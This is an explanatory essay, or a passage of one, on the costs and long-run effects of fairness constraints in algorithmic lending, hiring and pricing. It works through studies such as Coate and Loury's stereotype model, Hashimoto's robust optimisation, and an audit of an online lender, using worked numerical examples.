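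A larger simulation produced less encouraging results. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models a lending market with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using census data in which the men start out wealthier. Borrowers who repay become richer, and groups that are richer or get more loans apply more often. The researchers trained lenders to anticipate these responses and averaged the results over ten runs.

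| Lender's goal | Total profit | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 million | 1,181 |
| Profit with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.44 million | 1,087 |
| Profit with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 million | 47 |

Penalising the lender for violating equal opportunity cost it almost nothing but barely narrowed the wealth gap between men and women. The lender soon approved creditworthy men and women at similar rates, after which the penalty had no effect, and men still received about four times as many loans per person because they applied more. Penalising the wealth gap itself nearly closed it, but cost the lender about a third of its profit.

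That cost arises partly because the experiments gave each person a fixed probability of default. A loan could make a borrower richer but not more likely to repay, so the lender could not recover the cost of fairness in the way the lender with the 75% band did. Whether long-run feedback reduces the cost of fairness therefore depends on how borrowing affects a person's chance of repaying. Answering that requires evidence about real borrowers, not just a longer simulation or a better algorithm.

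Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, propose the long-run goal that each group's qualifications should improve by the same amount on average, rather than that groups should end up equally qualified. They find that this goal need not conflict with fairness in today's decisions.

### Evidence about later outcomes and the law on group cut-offs

The work on credit scores uses real scores and repayment rates, but the researchers assumed the effects of a loan rather than measuring them. Nobody in these studies observed the same people before and after a lender changed its rule. Valdrighi and colleagues follow applicants for only one step and leave longer periods to future work. Liu and colleagues warn that, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than any lender's decisions.

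The lender could gather its own evidence by extending the lottery it might already use to test its records. If it approves 300 randomly chosen people from the band, about 225 will repay, and it can offer them a second loan. If 90% of them repay again, the standard error will be about 2 percentage points. Parity needs a rate of about 87% to be profitable over two equally weighted years, so even this result would be only moderately strong evidence. To learn whether the loans made anyone more creditworthy, the lender could compare the later credit scores of everyone it approved at random with those of the people it declined at random.

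Both Liu and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that group-specific cut-offs also raise a legal problem. American law has allowed lenders to run special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to economically disadvantaged groups. A federal rule that took effect in July 2026 narrows this permission. According to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the rule prohibits or restricts programmes that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The NCLC says it practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

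A lender can still invest in borrowers without using group membership. In the two-year example, the most profitable rule in the table approves everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying this year. Everyone this adds is in group B, because nobody in group A has a chance between 75% and 90%. The rule earns $98,750 over the two years, $5,000 more than requiring parity this year alone. In the first year it approves all of group B but only 60% of group A, so it doesn't produce parity. If both groups had people just below break-even, a lower common cut-off would add applicants from each, and the gap between the groups could narrow or widen.

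## When people leave or invest less: feedback through participation and effort

So far, everyone the lender turned away has applied again the next year, but real applicants sometimes give up. Suppose people in group B know only that the lender approves 30% of them, and each year a third of those still applying, good and bad risks alike, stop. Without a constraint, the lender's profit falls from $45,000 to $40,000 in the second year and about $36,700 in the third. If parity kept everyone applying, it would earn the lender $37,500 every year. Parity would be more profitable from the third year on, although its total profit wouldn't catch up until the sixth.

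The whole loss comes from good applicants giving up. If only people in the 75% band gave up, the lender would lose nothing, because it wasn't going to lend to them. It could keep good applicants more cheaply by telling them in advance that they would qualify, which would hold its profit at $45,000. Parity is profitable here only if a low approval rate discourages people the lender wants and no cheaper measure would keep them.

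### Users who leave when a model serves them badly

Departures are harder to prevent when the model is itself the product. A speech recogniser that minimises average error may work badly for people with a minority accent, because they contribute little to the average. Some of them stop using it, so the next model has less data from them and may work even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this loop with an equation for the number of users in each group:

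$$n_g^{\text{next}} = n_g\,\nu(R_g) + b_g.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of users in group $g$, $R_g$ is their average loss, $\nu(R_g)$ is the share who stay at that loss, and $b_g$ is the number of newcomers.

In one of their examples, the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, but the model has to give everyone the same answer. A user's loss, $R$, is the squared distance from the right answer, and the share of users who stay is $e^{-R}$. When the groups are equal in size, the answer with the lowest average loss is 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and 37% stay. This balance is fair but unstable. Once one group is slightly larger, the best answer on average moves towards it, so more of its users stay and more of the other group's users leave.

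For $K$ equal groups with equal losses, a small gap in numbers grows if

$$\nu(R) + |\nu'(R)|\,\frac{\rho}{K} > 1,$$

where $|\nu'(R)|$ is how fast retention falls as the loss rises, and $\rho$ measures how strongly a shift in the mix of users changes the groups' losses. The first term is the part of the existing gap that survives because users stay. The second is the new gap that opens because the model has moved. In the example $\rho$ is 4, so the sum is 0.37 + 0.74, or about 1.10. A small gap therefore grows by about 10% a round and doubles in about seven.

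A loss that isn't strictly convex makes the balance even more fragile. If the loss is distance rather than squared distance, every answer between −1 and 1 is equally good when the groups are the same size, but one extra user in either group makes that group's answer the best.

The unfair outcome isn't necessarily bad for the firm. With 1,000 newcomers per group each round, the firm keeps about 3,160 users in total if it uses the fair answer. If the model gives one group exactly the right answer, nobody in that group leaves, so it grows by 1,000 users a round, while the other group has about 1,020. A firm that only wanted more users would choose the unfair model. Retention gives a firm a reason to be fair only if the firm can serve the smaller group better without losing many users from the larger one.

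### Training for the worst-off users

A firm often doesn't know which users belong to which group, so it can't constrain the difference between them. Hashimoto and colleagues instead use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst mix of users within a certain distance of the actual one. In practice, the firm picks a cut-off $\eta$ and minimises

$$E\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big],$$

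where $\ell$ is a user's loss. Users with losses below the cut-off don't count, and large losses count heavily. Suppose 90 users have a loss of 1 and 10 have a loss of 3. In ordinary training, the 10 account for a quarter of the total loss. With $\eta$ at 1, they account for all of it.

If the firm knows the smallest share of users any group could have, it can set the method so that the robust loss is an upper limit on every group's average loss. Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that keeping this limit low enough stops any group's share from falling below that minimum, though they concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice. In a simulation with two groups, accuracy under ordinary training started out high and similar for both. In most runs, it fell rapidly for one group after about 300 rounds, while the robust method kept its accuracy at about 80%.

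Hashimoto and colleagues then tested text autocompletion with real people. They trained systems on five mixes of African-American English and Standard-American English, using 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had classified by dialect. They recruited 1,000 users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with one of the systems. The users then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate who would stay over many rounds.

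For African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English. With a steady flow of newcomers, the increase in retention would double the long-run number of minority users. Whether the firm gains overall depends on the size of the groups. For example, if nine majority users joined for every minority user and majority retention fell from 85% to 84%, the firm would lose more majority users than it gained minority users.

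The evidence also relies on what users said they would do, as nobody observed them leaving. The users typed tweets that the researchers gave them instead of their own messages. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loan decisions because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Low expectations that confirm themselves

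People can also stay but put less effort into qualifying. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a model in which two groups of workers start out identical, yet employers correctly believe that one group is less skilled. Employers decide whom to promote to a demanding job. They see each worker's test score and group, but not whether the worker has the skill for the job. Every worker wants the promotion, and acquiring the skill takes some workers more effort than others.

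Let $\omega$ be the value of promotion to a worker, $c$ the cost of acquiring the skill and $s$ the score needed. Let $F_q(s)$ and $F_u(s)$ be the chances that a qualified and an unqualified worker score below $s$. A worker acquires the skill if

$$c \le \omega\,\big[F_u(s) - F_q(s)\big].$$

The bracket is how much the skill raises the chance of promotion. It is close to zero when the standard is so low that nearly everyone gets promoted or so high that hardly anyone does. Employers set the standard based on the share of the group they believe is qualified, and the standard affects how many people become qualified, so more than one belief can prove correct.

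Coate and Loury illustrate this with a test whose result is pass, fail or unclear. Suppose qualified workers pass 70% of the time and unqualified workers fail 80% of the time, with all other results unclear. Promotion is worth 0.7 to a worker, and workers' costs of acquiring the skill are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The employer earns $2,000 by promoting a qualified worker and loses $3,000 by promoting an unqualified one. The employer then profits on average from promoting workers with unclear results if more than half the group is qualified.

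If employers promote people with unclear results, the skill raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That increase is worth 0.56, so 56% of workers acquire the skill, which is enough to justify the generous policy. If employers promote only those who pass, the skill raises the chance from zero to 70%. That increase is worth 0.49, so 49% acquire the skill, which is few enough to justify the cautious policy. Employers can therefore treat group W generously and group B cautiously indefinitely without seeing evidence that they are wrong.

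### When a promotion mandate works and when it backfires

Coate and Loury then require every employer to promote the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. If 95% of workers are in group W, the most profitable way to comply is to keep group W's promotions the same and promote more people from group B, including some who fail the test.

The table shows the long-run result in this high-reward market and in a low-reward one, where promotion is worth only 0.5 to workers and promoting a qualified worker earns the employer $3,600.

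| Market and policy | Share of B qualified | Share of B promoted | Profit per worker in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward, no mandate | 49% | 34.3% | $686 |
| High reward, mandate | 44% | 64.8% | $256 |
| High reward, B has the same standard as W | 56% | 64.8% | $856 |
| Low reward, no mandate | 35% | 24.5% | $882 |
| Low reward, mandate | 40% | 52.0% | $1,080 |

In the low-reward market, the mandate moves group B to the better outcome. Profit per group B worker drops to $750 at first but passes its old level in the third round of hiring. The regulator can then lift the mandate, because employers now want to treat the groups alike. In the high-reward market, the mandate nearly doubles group B's promotion rate, but fewer of its members acquire the skill and profit falls by more than 60%. Coate and Loury call this outcome patronising. Employers still believe, correctly, that group B is less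 skilled, and they would return to their old standard if the mandate ended.

Under the mandate, promoting people with unclear results makes the skill more valuable, because a qualified worker is then certain of promotion, but promoting people who fail makes it less valuable, because workers can then be promoted without it. In the low-reward market, employers at first have to promote about 8% of those who fail, which isn't enough to cancel the benefit. In the high-reward market they have to promote about 14%, which is enough to cancel it. Fewer people then acquire the skill, so employers have to promote still more of those who fail.

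Coate and Loury show that a mandate is sure to end the stereotype if a higher standard always means fewer promotions, even after workers have adjusted to it. They suggest this is likely when either the test reveals little about skill or the average worker would find the skill a poor investment even with the best possible incentives. The low-reward market is an example of the second case, because the skill costs 0.5 on average and is worth at most 0.40. Even when a mandate ends the stereotype, it may do so by lowering employers' opinion of group W, which would leave both groups worse off.

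All employers would earn more if group B faced the same standard as group W, but no employer can bring this about alone. Workers decide whether to acquire the skill before they know who will employ them, so one employer's standard hardly affects that decision. A lender that adopts parity by itself is likewise unlikely to see this kind of gain unless its applicants are preparing specifically for its decisions.

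Paying group B workers a bonus for promotion is usually safer than a mandate, because it raises their return to acquiring the skill, whatever standard employers set for promotion. Paying employers to promote them can lower that standard too far, as the mandate does. But if the group is so discouraged that nobody in it acquires the skill and employers promote none of its members, neither payment works, and a mandate may be the only way to start changing this.

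Laboratory evidence on hiring subsidies is more encouraging. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created an experimental labour market in which firms discriminated against some workers, then subsidised firms for hiring those workers. Subsidies of different sizes and durations all practically eliminated the discrimination. But firms can refuse a subsidy, so the experiment doesn't show that a strict quota would work as well.

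### One rule for groups whose scores mean different things

Coate and Loury assume that a given score is equally good evidence of skill in both groups. An algorithm's scores may not be. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extended the model to groups whose data differ, with an institution that keeps updating its rule to maximise its own benefit. (Liu also led the earlier work on how loans change credit scores.)

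In one of their cases, a cut-off of $h_1$ perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people in group 1, but group 2 needs a higher cut-off, $h_2$. Suppose $h_1$ is 0.3, $h_2$ is 0.5, and acceptance is worth 0.7 to an applicant. Each group has 100 people, and the firm gains $100 for each qualified person it accepts and loses $100 for each unqualified one.

| Cut-off | Group 1 qualified | Group 2 qualified | Profit |
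|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for both | 70% | 42% | $8,880 |
| 0.5 for both | 50% | 70% | $10,571 |
| 0.3 for group 1, 0.5 for group 2 | 70% | 70% | $14,000 |

With a single cut-off, the market settles at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on where it starts, and people in the badly assessed group have less reason to qualify. A cut-off of about 0.42 would lead 58% of each group to qualify, but any small disturbance would push the market away from it. Separate cut-offs give both groups the best incentive and earn the firm the most, so the firm loses money if it ignores group membership, which many people would consider the fair thing to do.

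This depends on having a perfect rule for each group. Without one, even a single group can settle at any of several levels of qualification, and a separate rule may leave it at a low one. In simulations with American credit scores, separate rules raised the share of white and Asian applicants who qualified and lowered it for Black and Hispanic applicants. The changes were under three percentage points in one version of the simulations but could be much larger if the costs of qualifying followed a different pattern.

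Liu and colleagues also tried subsidising the cost of qualifying. They proved that a subsidy always creates a better equilibrium, but the market may not reach it. In the simulations, a subsidy for Black applicants generally raised the share who qualified. A very large subsidy lowered that share, because the lender's rule and the applicants' responses began to cycle, each changing in response to the other. They warn that their assumptions may not suit lending, since a borrower who has done everything right can still default after an economic shock.

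### Cashiers who did less under biased managers

There is field evidence that people work less for managers who think badly of their group. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets over 4,371 scheduled working days. They counted the 28% with North African or Sub-Saharan African names as minority workers. The managers took an Implicit Association Test, which measured how readily they connected North African names with words such as "incompetent".

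A computer program set the new cashiers' shifts without their input, so each cashier worked with more biased managers on some days and less biased managers on others. The researchers compared the change in minority cashiers' performance between those days with the change in other cashiers' performance. This comparison removes the effect of managers who are bad at managing everyone.

| Outcome | Effect on minority cashiers of one standard deviation more bias | Average for all cashiers |
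|---|---|---|
| Absence | +1 percentage point | 1.6% |
| Items scanned per minute | −0.28 | 18.5 |
| Seconds between customers | +1.2 | 28.7 |

Minority cashiers also left work earlier on days with more biased managers. When absences are included, each additional standard deviation of manager bias reduced their paid work by about eight minutes a day. The average manager was 1.35 standard deviations from having no bias, and Glover and colleagues estimate that removing the bias would have raised minority cashiers' pay by about 2.5%.

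Biased managers less often asked the cashiers to do the cleaning, and the cashiers were less likely to remember those managers later. The cashiers didn't report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks. Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers probably dealt with the cashiers less, and that the cashiers made less effort as a result.

The firm would have struggled to spot the problem in its own records, because minority and majority cashiers performed about equally over all days. On days with unbiased managers, though, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the firm held minority applicants to a higher standard because it expected less of them. If so, it was turning away people who would have done as well as its majority cashiers under an unbiased manager. The 9% figure is less certain than the others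 because only about a tenth of the working days were with unbiased managers.

Bias clearly lowered minority workers' output, but the study found little sign that it lowered the stores' total output. Average performance across all cashiers was no worse under biased managers, perhaps because majority cashiers did slightly better with them. The study also can't test whether low expectations discourage people from acquiring skills, because a cashier's skills don't change with the manager on duty that day. It supports a more direct version of Coate and Loury's loop, in which effort responds to treatment within a day.

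### When a constraint makes accuracy less worthwhile

Firms can also put in less effort. In *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) consider a firm that decides how much to spend on making its algorithm accurate. They compare equal opportunity with equal treatment, which means using one cut-off for everyone regardless of group. The algorithm separates good applicants from bad ones less well in the protected group, so equal opportunity requires the firm to accept riskier people from that group or turn away safer people from the other. Accuracy then earns the firm less, so the firm spends less on it.

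Everyone can lose when a constraint discourages investment. Suppose a lender in a riskier market has the same $100 gain and $400 loss, and 1,000 applicants in each group. It can identify 300 people in group A and 100 in group B who each have a 90% chance of repaying. The rest average 60%. For $12,000 a year, it can buy data that identifies another 200 good applicants in group A and 100 in group B. With one cut-off, the data adds $15,000 to profit, so the lender buys it. Under demographic parity, the smaller number of identifiable good applicants in group B limits how many loans the lender can profitably make to group A. The data then adds only $10,000, so the lender doesn't buy it.

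| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Profit after paying for any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, with the data | 500 | 200 | $23,000 |
| Parity, without the data | 100 | 100 | $10,000 |

Fu and colleagues find the same pattern under equal opportunity when the market is risky. A less accurate firm becomes more cautious and raises its cut-offs, which can outweigh the lower cut-off that the constraint was meant to give the protected group. They also model an algorithm that learns more about a group as the firm approves more of its members. The pattern persists because the firm approves fewer people under the constraint and so learns more slowly. In another extension, equal opportunity leads the protected group to become as creditworthy as the other. The firm still spends less on accuracy, although that alone doesn't mean everyone is worse off.

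The result depends on which predictions the investment improves. In the paper's model, a single investment improves predictions for both groups, but more for the group the algorithm already predicts well. Suppose instead that the original lender, which earns $45,000 without a constraint, could buy data only about group B's 75% band, dividing it into 350 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 350 with a 60% chance. Without a constraint, the data is worth $17,500. Under parity it is worth $22,500, because the lender no longer has to make loss-making loans to keep the approval rates equal. If the data cost $20,000, the lender would buy it only under parity. Its profit would then be $40,000, so parity would cost it $5,000 a year instead of $7,500.

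### What data could tell these loops apart

Coate and Loury let workers' skills change but keep the accuracy of the test fixed. Fu and colleagues, in their main model, keep skills fixed and let the test's accuracy change. Coate and Loury also start with employers who hold group B to a higher standard, so a mandate works against existing unequal treatment. Fu and colleagues start with a firm that treats everyone alike, so the constraint introduces a difference in treatment.

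Fu and colleagues start from a single standard for both groups, which would solve Coate and Loury's problem because both groups would have the same incentive to acquire the skill. Coate and Loury set this policy aside because a regulator can't see everything an employer relied on. A regulator could check an algorithm's inputs and cut-off more easily. But a single standard works only if scores mean the same thing in both groups, and the market with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 shows what can happen if they don't. A lender can check whether they do by approving some applicants at random and comparing the two groups' repayment at each score.

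A firm needs information about everyone in the group, not just those it accepts, to tell whether a constraint is improving skills or producing patronising standards. Under a promotion mandate, the share of promoted group B workers who are qualified falls from 100% to 68% in the market with high rewards and to 77% in the market with low rewards. A manager who looked only at the promoted workers would think the mandate had failed in both markets. But across the whole of group B, the share that fails the test rises from 41% to 45% with high rewards and falls from 52% to 48% with low rewards.

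To test for Fu and colleagues' loop, a researcher could measure what lenders spend on data and how well they predict repayment in each group, before and after a fairness rule takes effect, and compare the changes with those at similar lenders the rule doesn't cover. If accuracy worsens and approvals fall for both groups, the results fit the loop. If lenders spend more on data about the group they used to predict badly, the rule is having the opposite effect.

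To measure departures, a firm could randomly assign users to an ordinary or a robust model and count how many in each group remain months later. It should also record how much each user is worth, because keeping more users doesn't always mean more profit.

Lenders can estimate how much rejected applicants would have to change to get approval. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, did this with mortgage data and found that rejected women needed more effort than rejected men, even when the model met standard parity criteria. One version of their training method cut the gap by more than half with only a modest change in predictions. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell but stayed positive. The study doesn't follow applicants after the model changes, so it can't show whether more women would make the effort, or whether their loans would make up for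 the lower return.

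## When all four assumptions hold: the costs that remain and what better data changes

Suppose the lender's records are complete and correct, its applicants come back unchanged every year, and only one rule earns the highest profit. The second bracket of the identity is then zero, so demographic parity does cost the lender $7,500 a year. The lender may still have reason to accept that cost, because an accurate estimate can reflect an injustice from long before anyone applied for a loan.

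### Accurate predictions about an unjust world

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes two ways injustice gets into data. An accuracy-affecting injustice makes the data wrong. If biased managers give women worse reviews than men who work equally well, a model trained on those reviews will underestimate women. A nonaccuracy-affecting injustice changes people's lives, and the data record the result correctly. If employers have discriminated against Black workers, Black applicants may have lower incomes and really be more likely to miss loan payments.

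De-Arteaga and colleagues apply this distinction to firms. Fixing wrong data can in principle make a firm both fairer and more profitable, as with the bank that underestimates women. If the data are already right, becoming fairer may mean giving up profit.

They put Staples' online prices in this group. Staples gave discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store, according to VentureBeat's report on a Wall Street Journal investigation. According to excerpts from the investigation on the blog mathbabe (2013), prices varied for about a third of more than 1,000 products, and the two prices differed by about 8% on average. Distance to a rival's store appeared to explain over 90% of the pattern.

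Equal prices can reduce a shop's profit even when its data contain no mistakes. Suppose an item costs the shop $80. Nearby, 1,000 customers live close to a rival and will pay at most $92, while another 1,000 live farther from the rival and will pay up to $100. The shop earns $32,000 if it charges each group its maximum. If it must charge everyone the same price, its best choice is $92, which earns $24,000. Equal prices cost the shop $8,000 and save each of the more distant customers $8.

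De-Arteaga and colleagues put Amazon's choice of delivery areas, which was based on where its Prime members lived, in the same group. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where same-day delivery was available, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by MIT Technology Review (2016). In Boston, the service left out Roxbury, where about 59% of residents are Black, but covered every bordering zip code, according to Fortune (2016).

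A week after Bloomberg's report, Amazon confirmed that it would extend the service to Roxbury, according to WBUR's *How To Teach Ethics To Algorithms* (2016). Amazon is therefore a less clear example than Staples. If the bad publicity would have cost more than the extra deliveries, leaving Roxbury out was a mistake even if only profit mattered. People who can't get same-day delivery also have less reason to join Prime, so low membership may partly result from poor service. Amazon's membership figures could be accurate while its objective left out both the cost of bad publicity and the effect of service on membership.

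Hellman argues that a firm has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. A firm does this when it bases a decision on the injustice or its direct effects and so makes the harm worse. In one of her examples, a victim of domestic abuse is more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices risk accurately charges her more. In another, an applicant lacks skills because her school was unfairly underfunded, so an employer rejects her. Neither firm caused the original injustice, and both have ordinary business reasons for their decisions.

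Those business reasons can outweigh the moral one. Hellman thinks they don't in the insurer's case, but she accepts that in hiring and lending her principle may help only people who fall just short of the usual standard. Those are also the people a firm loses least by accepting. A firm can't be certain that an injustice caused the pattern in its data, but Hellman says it should act on the best evidence it has. Some philosophers make arguments that don't depend on the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Eidelson's argument that banks should care about perpetuating inequality between social groups because that inequality does harm.

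Competition can make the moral choice ruinous for a single firm. Suppose it costs an insurer $200 a year to cover each of 990 ordinary customers and $1,200 to cover each of 10 abuse victims. The insurer breaks even if it charges everyone $210, but a rival that prices by risk can offer the ordinary customers $200. If they all switch, the first insurer keeps only the ten victims and loses $990 on each. Hellman concludes that a law may be necessary to protect insurers that act well, and notes that many American states have adopted one. Under such a law, ordinary customers each pay $10 more than it costs to cover them.

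### When a constraint leaves everyone worse off

Even someone who accepts Hellman's principle may doubt that a fairness constraint is a good way to follow it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues, 2023) argues that common constraints can harm the groups they are meant to protect. In college admissions, for example, a constraint can produce a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than one the college could have chosen directly.

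*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), an earlier paper from Goel's group, gives the criticism a formal statement. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a set of utility functions that represent the preferences of everyone with a stake in a decision. A policy $d$ is strongly Pareto dominated if the decision-maker could adopt another policy $d'$ such that

$$u(d') > u(d) \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

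Everyone with a stake would then prefer $d'$. The paper proves that if these people agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, every policy on the Pareto frontier uses group-specific cut-offs. Many causal definitions of fairness rule out those policies. One of these definitions limits how race may influence a decision, for instance through test scores, and the paper shows that it can force a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

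The lender can have a similar problem with ordinary demographic parity. Suppose group B's lower band repays 68% of the time, so each loan to the band loses $60. A good loan in group A earns only $50, so the lender won't make a loan to that band in order to keep a good one in group A. The cheapest way to reach parity is to turn away 300 good applicants in group A.

| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Gap in approval rates | Profit |
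|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 600 | 300 | 30 points | $45,000 |
| Demographic parity | 300 | 300 | None | $30,000 |
| 100 extra loans to B | 600 | 400 | 20 points | $39,000 |
| 250 extra loans to B | 600 | 550 | 5 points | $30,000 |

Compared with parity, making 100 extra loans to group B gives both groups more loans and the lender $9,000 more profit. The lender could also make 250 extra loans to group B, leaving a gap of only 5 points, and earn the same profit as under parity. Parity has this fault only when the band's repayment rate is below 70%, because a loan to the band then loses more than a good loan earns. In the original example, the band repays 75% of the time, so parity doesn't have this fault.

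*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) also finds that maximising welfare under a fairness constraint can harm both groups. It proposes instead that the decision-maker first find the policies that can't be improved for one group without hurting the other, then choose the fairest of them.

A defender of parity can answer that the comparison leaves out the value of equality. Someone who thinks unequal approval rates are wrong in themselves may prefer 300 loans to each group over 600 and 400. If $\mathcal{U}$ includes that person's preferences, parity is no longer dominated. This answer is stronger when applicants compete with one another than when one person's loan leaves no one else worse off. For example, if people use the loans to bid for the same houses, 300 extra loans to group A could leave group B worse off.

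A better policy may also exist that no one chooses. If a regulator dropped parity, this lender would go back to making 300 loans to group B, no more than it made under parity. Under the 80 percent rule, it would make 600 loans to group A and 480 to group B, and earn $34,200. Both groups and the lender would do better than under full parity, so the problem here is requiring exact equality, not having a fairness rule at all.

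Some definitions of fairness avoid the problem by requiring improvement instead of equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the firm could improve that accuracy without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. A firm can't meet that standard by making its predictions worse for the advantaged group.

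### Four fairness standards at once

A firm that has to satisfy several definitions of fairness together will usually lose more. Let $T$ be the share of future repayers that a lender approves, $F$ the share of future defaulters it approves, and $\pi_g$ the share of group $g$ who would repay. Equalized odds makes $T$ and $F$ the same in both groups. Demographic parity then requires

$$\pi_A T + (1-\pi_A)F = \pi_B T + (1-\pi_B)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (\pi_A-\pi_B)(T-F)=0.$$

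If the groups repay at different rates, $T$ must equal $F$. The lender would then approve future defaulters at the same rate as future repayers, so its decisions would be unrelated to repayment.

Predictive parity requires the same repayment rate among approved people in each group. When $T$ equals $F$, the approved people in each group repay at that group's overall rate, and those rates differ, so the lender can't satisfy all these definitions exactly unless it approves nobody.

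A classifier can approximately satisfy several fairness criteria at once, and Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, measured how much this reduces performance. They allowed groups to differ by at most 5 percentage points in each of four rates: the approval rate (demographic parity), the approval rate among people with good outcomes, the approval rate among people with bad outcomes, and the rate of good outcomes among approved people. They trained a neural network to predict reoffending in the COMPAS data and high incomes in American census data, then adjusted its decisions. They averaged the results over 50 random splits.

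| Requirement | Accuracy on COMPAS | Accuracy on incomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 79% |
| Demographic parity, by an existing method | 67% | 78% |
| All four standards, ideal adjustment | 62% | 69% |
| All four standards, Jiang and Dobriban's method | 61% | 69% |

The ideal adjustment used the test records to find the most accurate decisions that met all four standards. No firm could do this, because it would need to know the outcomes in advance. Even so, accuracy fell by 6 points on COMPAS and 10 points on the income data. A better method of adjusting this network's decisions would therefore not have avoided the loss.

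The network's decisions still differed between groups on standards that Jiang and Dobriban hadn't imposed. Under the ideal adjustment, the gap between groups in how often a negative prediction was wrong grew from 3 to 16 points on COMPAS and from 8 to 23 points on incomes. In a separate test on incomes, they limited three gaps to 10 points each: this one, the gap in good outcomes among approved people, and the gap in equal opportunity. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in approval rates doubled from 24 to 48 points.

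These figures show that a trade-off can be severe when a firm combines several standards. They are less informative about a firm that has chosen one, since demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by about a point. The adjustment is also ideal only for the scores from one network. It couldn't use information the network lacked or correct the network's mistakes about particular people.

### A lending error that helped some borrowers and hurt others

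Correcting a firm's scores may not help every disadvantaged group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited an American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had all the information its model used, plus repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. The law bars such lenders from asking about race or gender, so the platform estimated them from borrowers' names and addresses.

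The audit compared how profitable loans to each group were. A lender that judges risk correctly charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover expected losses. In a competitive market, loans to every group should then earn about the same return. If one group's loans earn more, the lender is probably charging that group too much for its risk. Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which a loan's repayments are worth exactly the amount lent.

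| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this test, Black borrowers and men were getting relatively cheap loans for their risk, and women relatively expensive ones. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so Coots and colleagues checked whether the groups with low returns were safer borrowers. They found that Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest losses and the highest target returns. They also checked whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. They used later loan applications to estimate what returns would have been if everyone had accepted the first loan they were offered, and found the same gaps.

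The most likely cause was an error in the lender's estimates of risk. The lender withheld its own scores, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt its model from the same information, without race or gender. The rebuilt model underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and slightly overestimated how often women did. The lender's actual interest rates suggested the same errors, because at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

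When they added race and gender to the model, its estimates matched the observed default rates for every group. They then estimated how the lender's decisions would change. The last column is the annual percentage rate, the yearly cost of a loan.

| Borrowers | Change in approval rate | Change in average annual percentage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 points | Almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
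| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial groups | +1 point | Almost none |

For women, the result resembles the example of the bank that underestimates their chances of repaying, since correcting the error would lead the lender to approve more of them. But for Black borrowers, the correction would make loans more expensive and widen the approval gap between them and other racial groups by about 4 points. A firm that finds a biased estimate therefore can't assume that fixing it will narrow the gaps between groups.

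Hellman's distinction helps explain why some people might object to the correction. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers who look alike in the data may differ in whether friends and family can help them through a bad month, though they can't tell whether this caused the error. If past discrimination left Black families with less money to lend one another, a correct estimate would count the effects of that discrimination against Black borrowers. The error in the original model unintentionally reduced this disadvantage.

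American law is also an obstacle to this correction, because it treats the use of race or gender in a lending model as disparate treatment. With the data it had, the lender couldn't easily have a model that both ignored race and gender and charged equally risky people the same. It is also unclear whether the correction would raise profit much. Adding race and gender barely improved the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk. The chance that it would rate a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer rose from 66.5% to 66.7%, a difference well within the margin of error.

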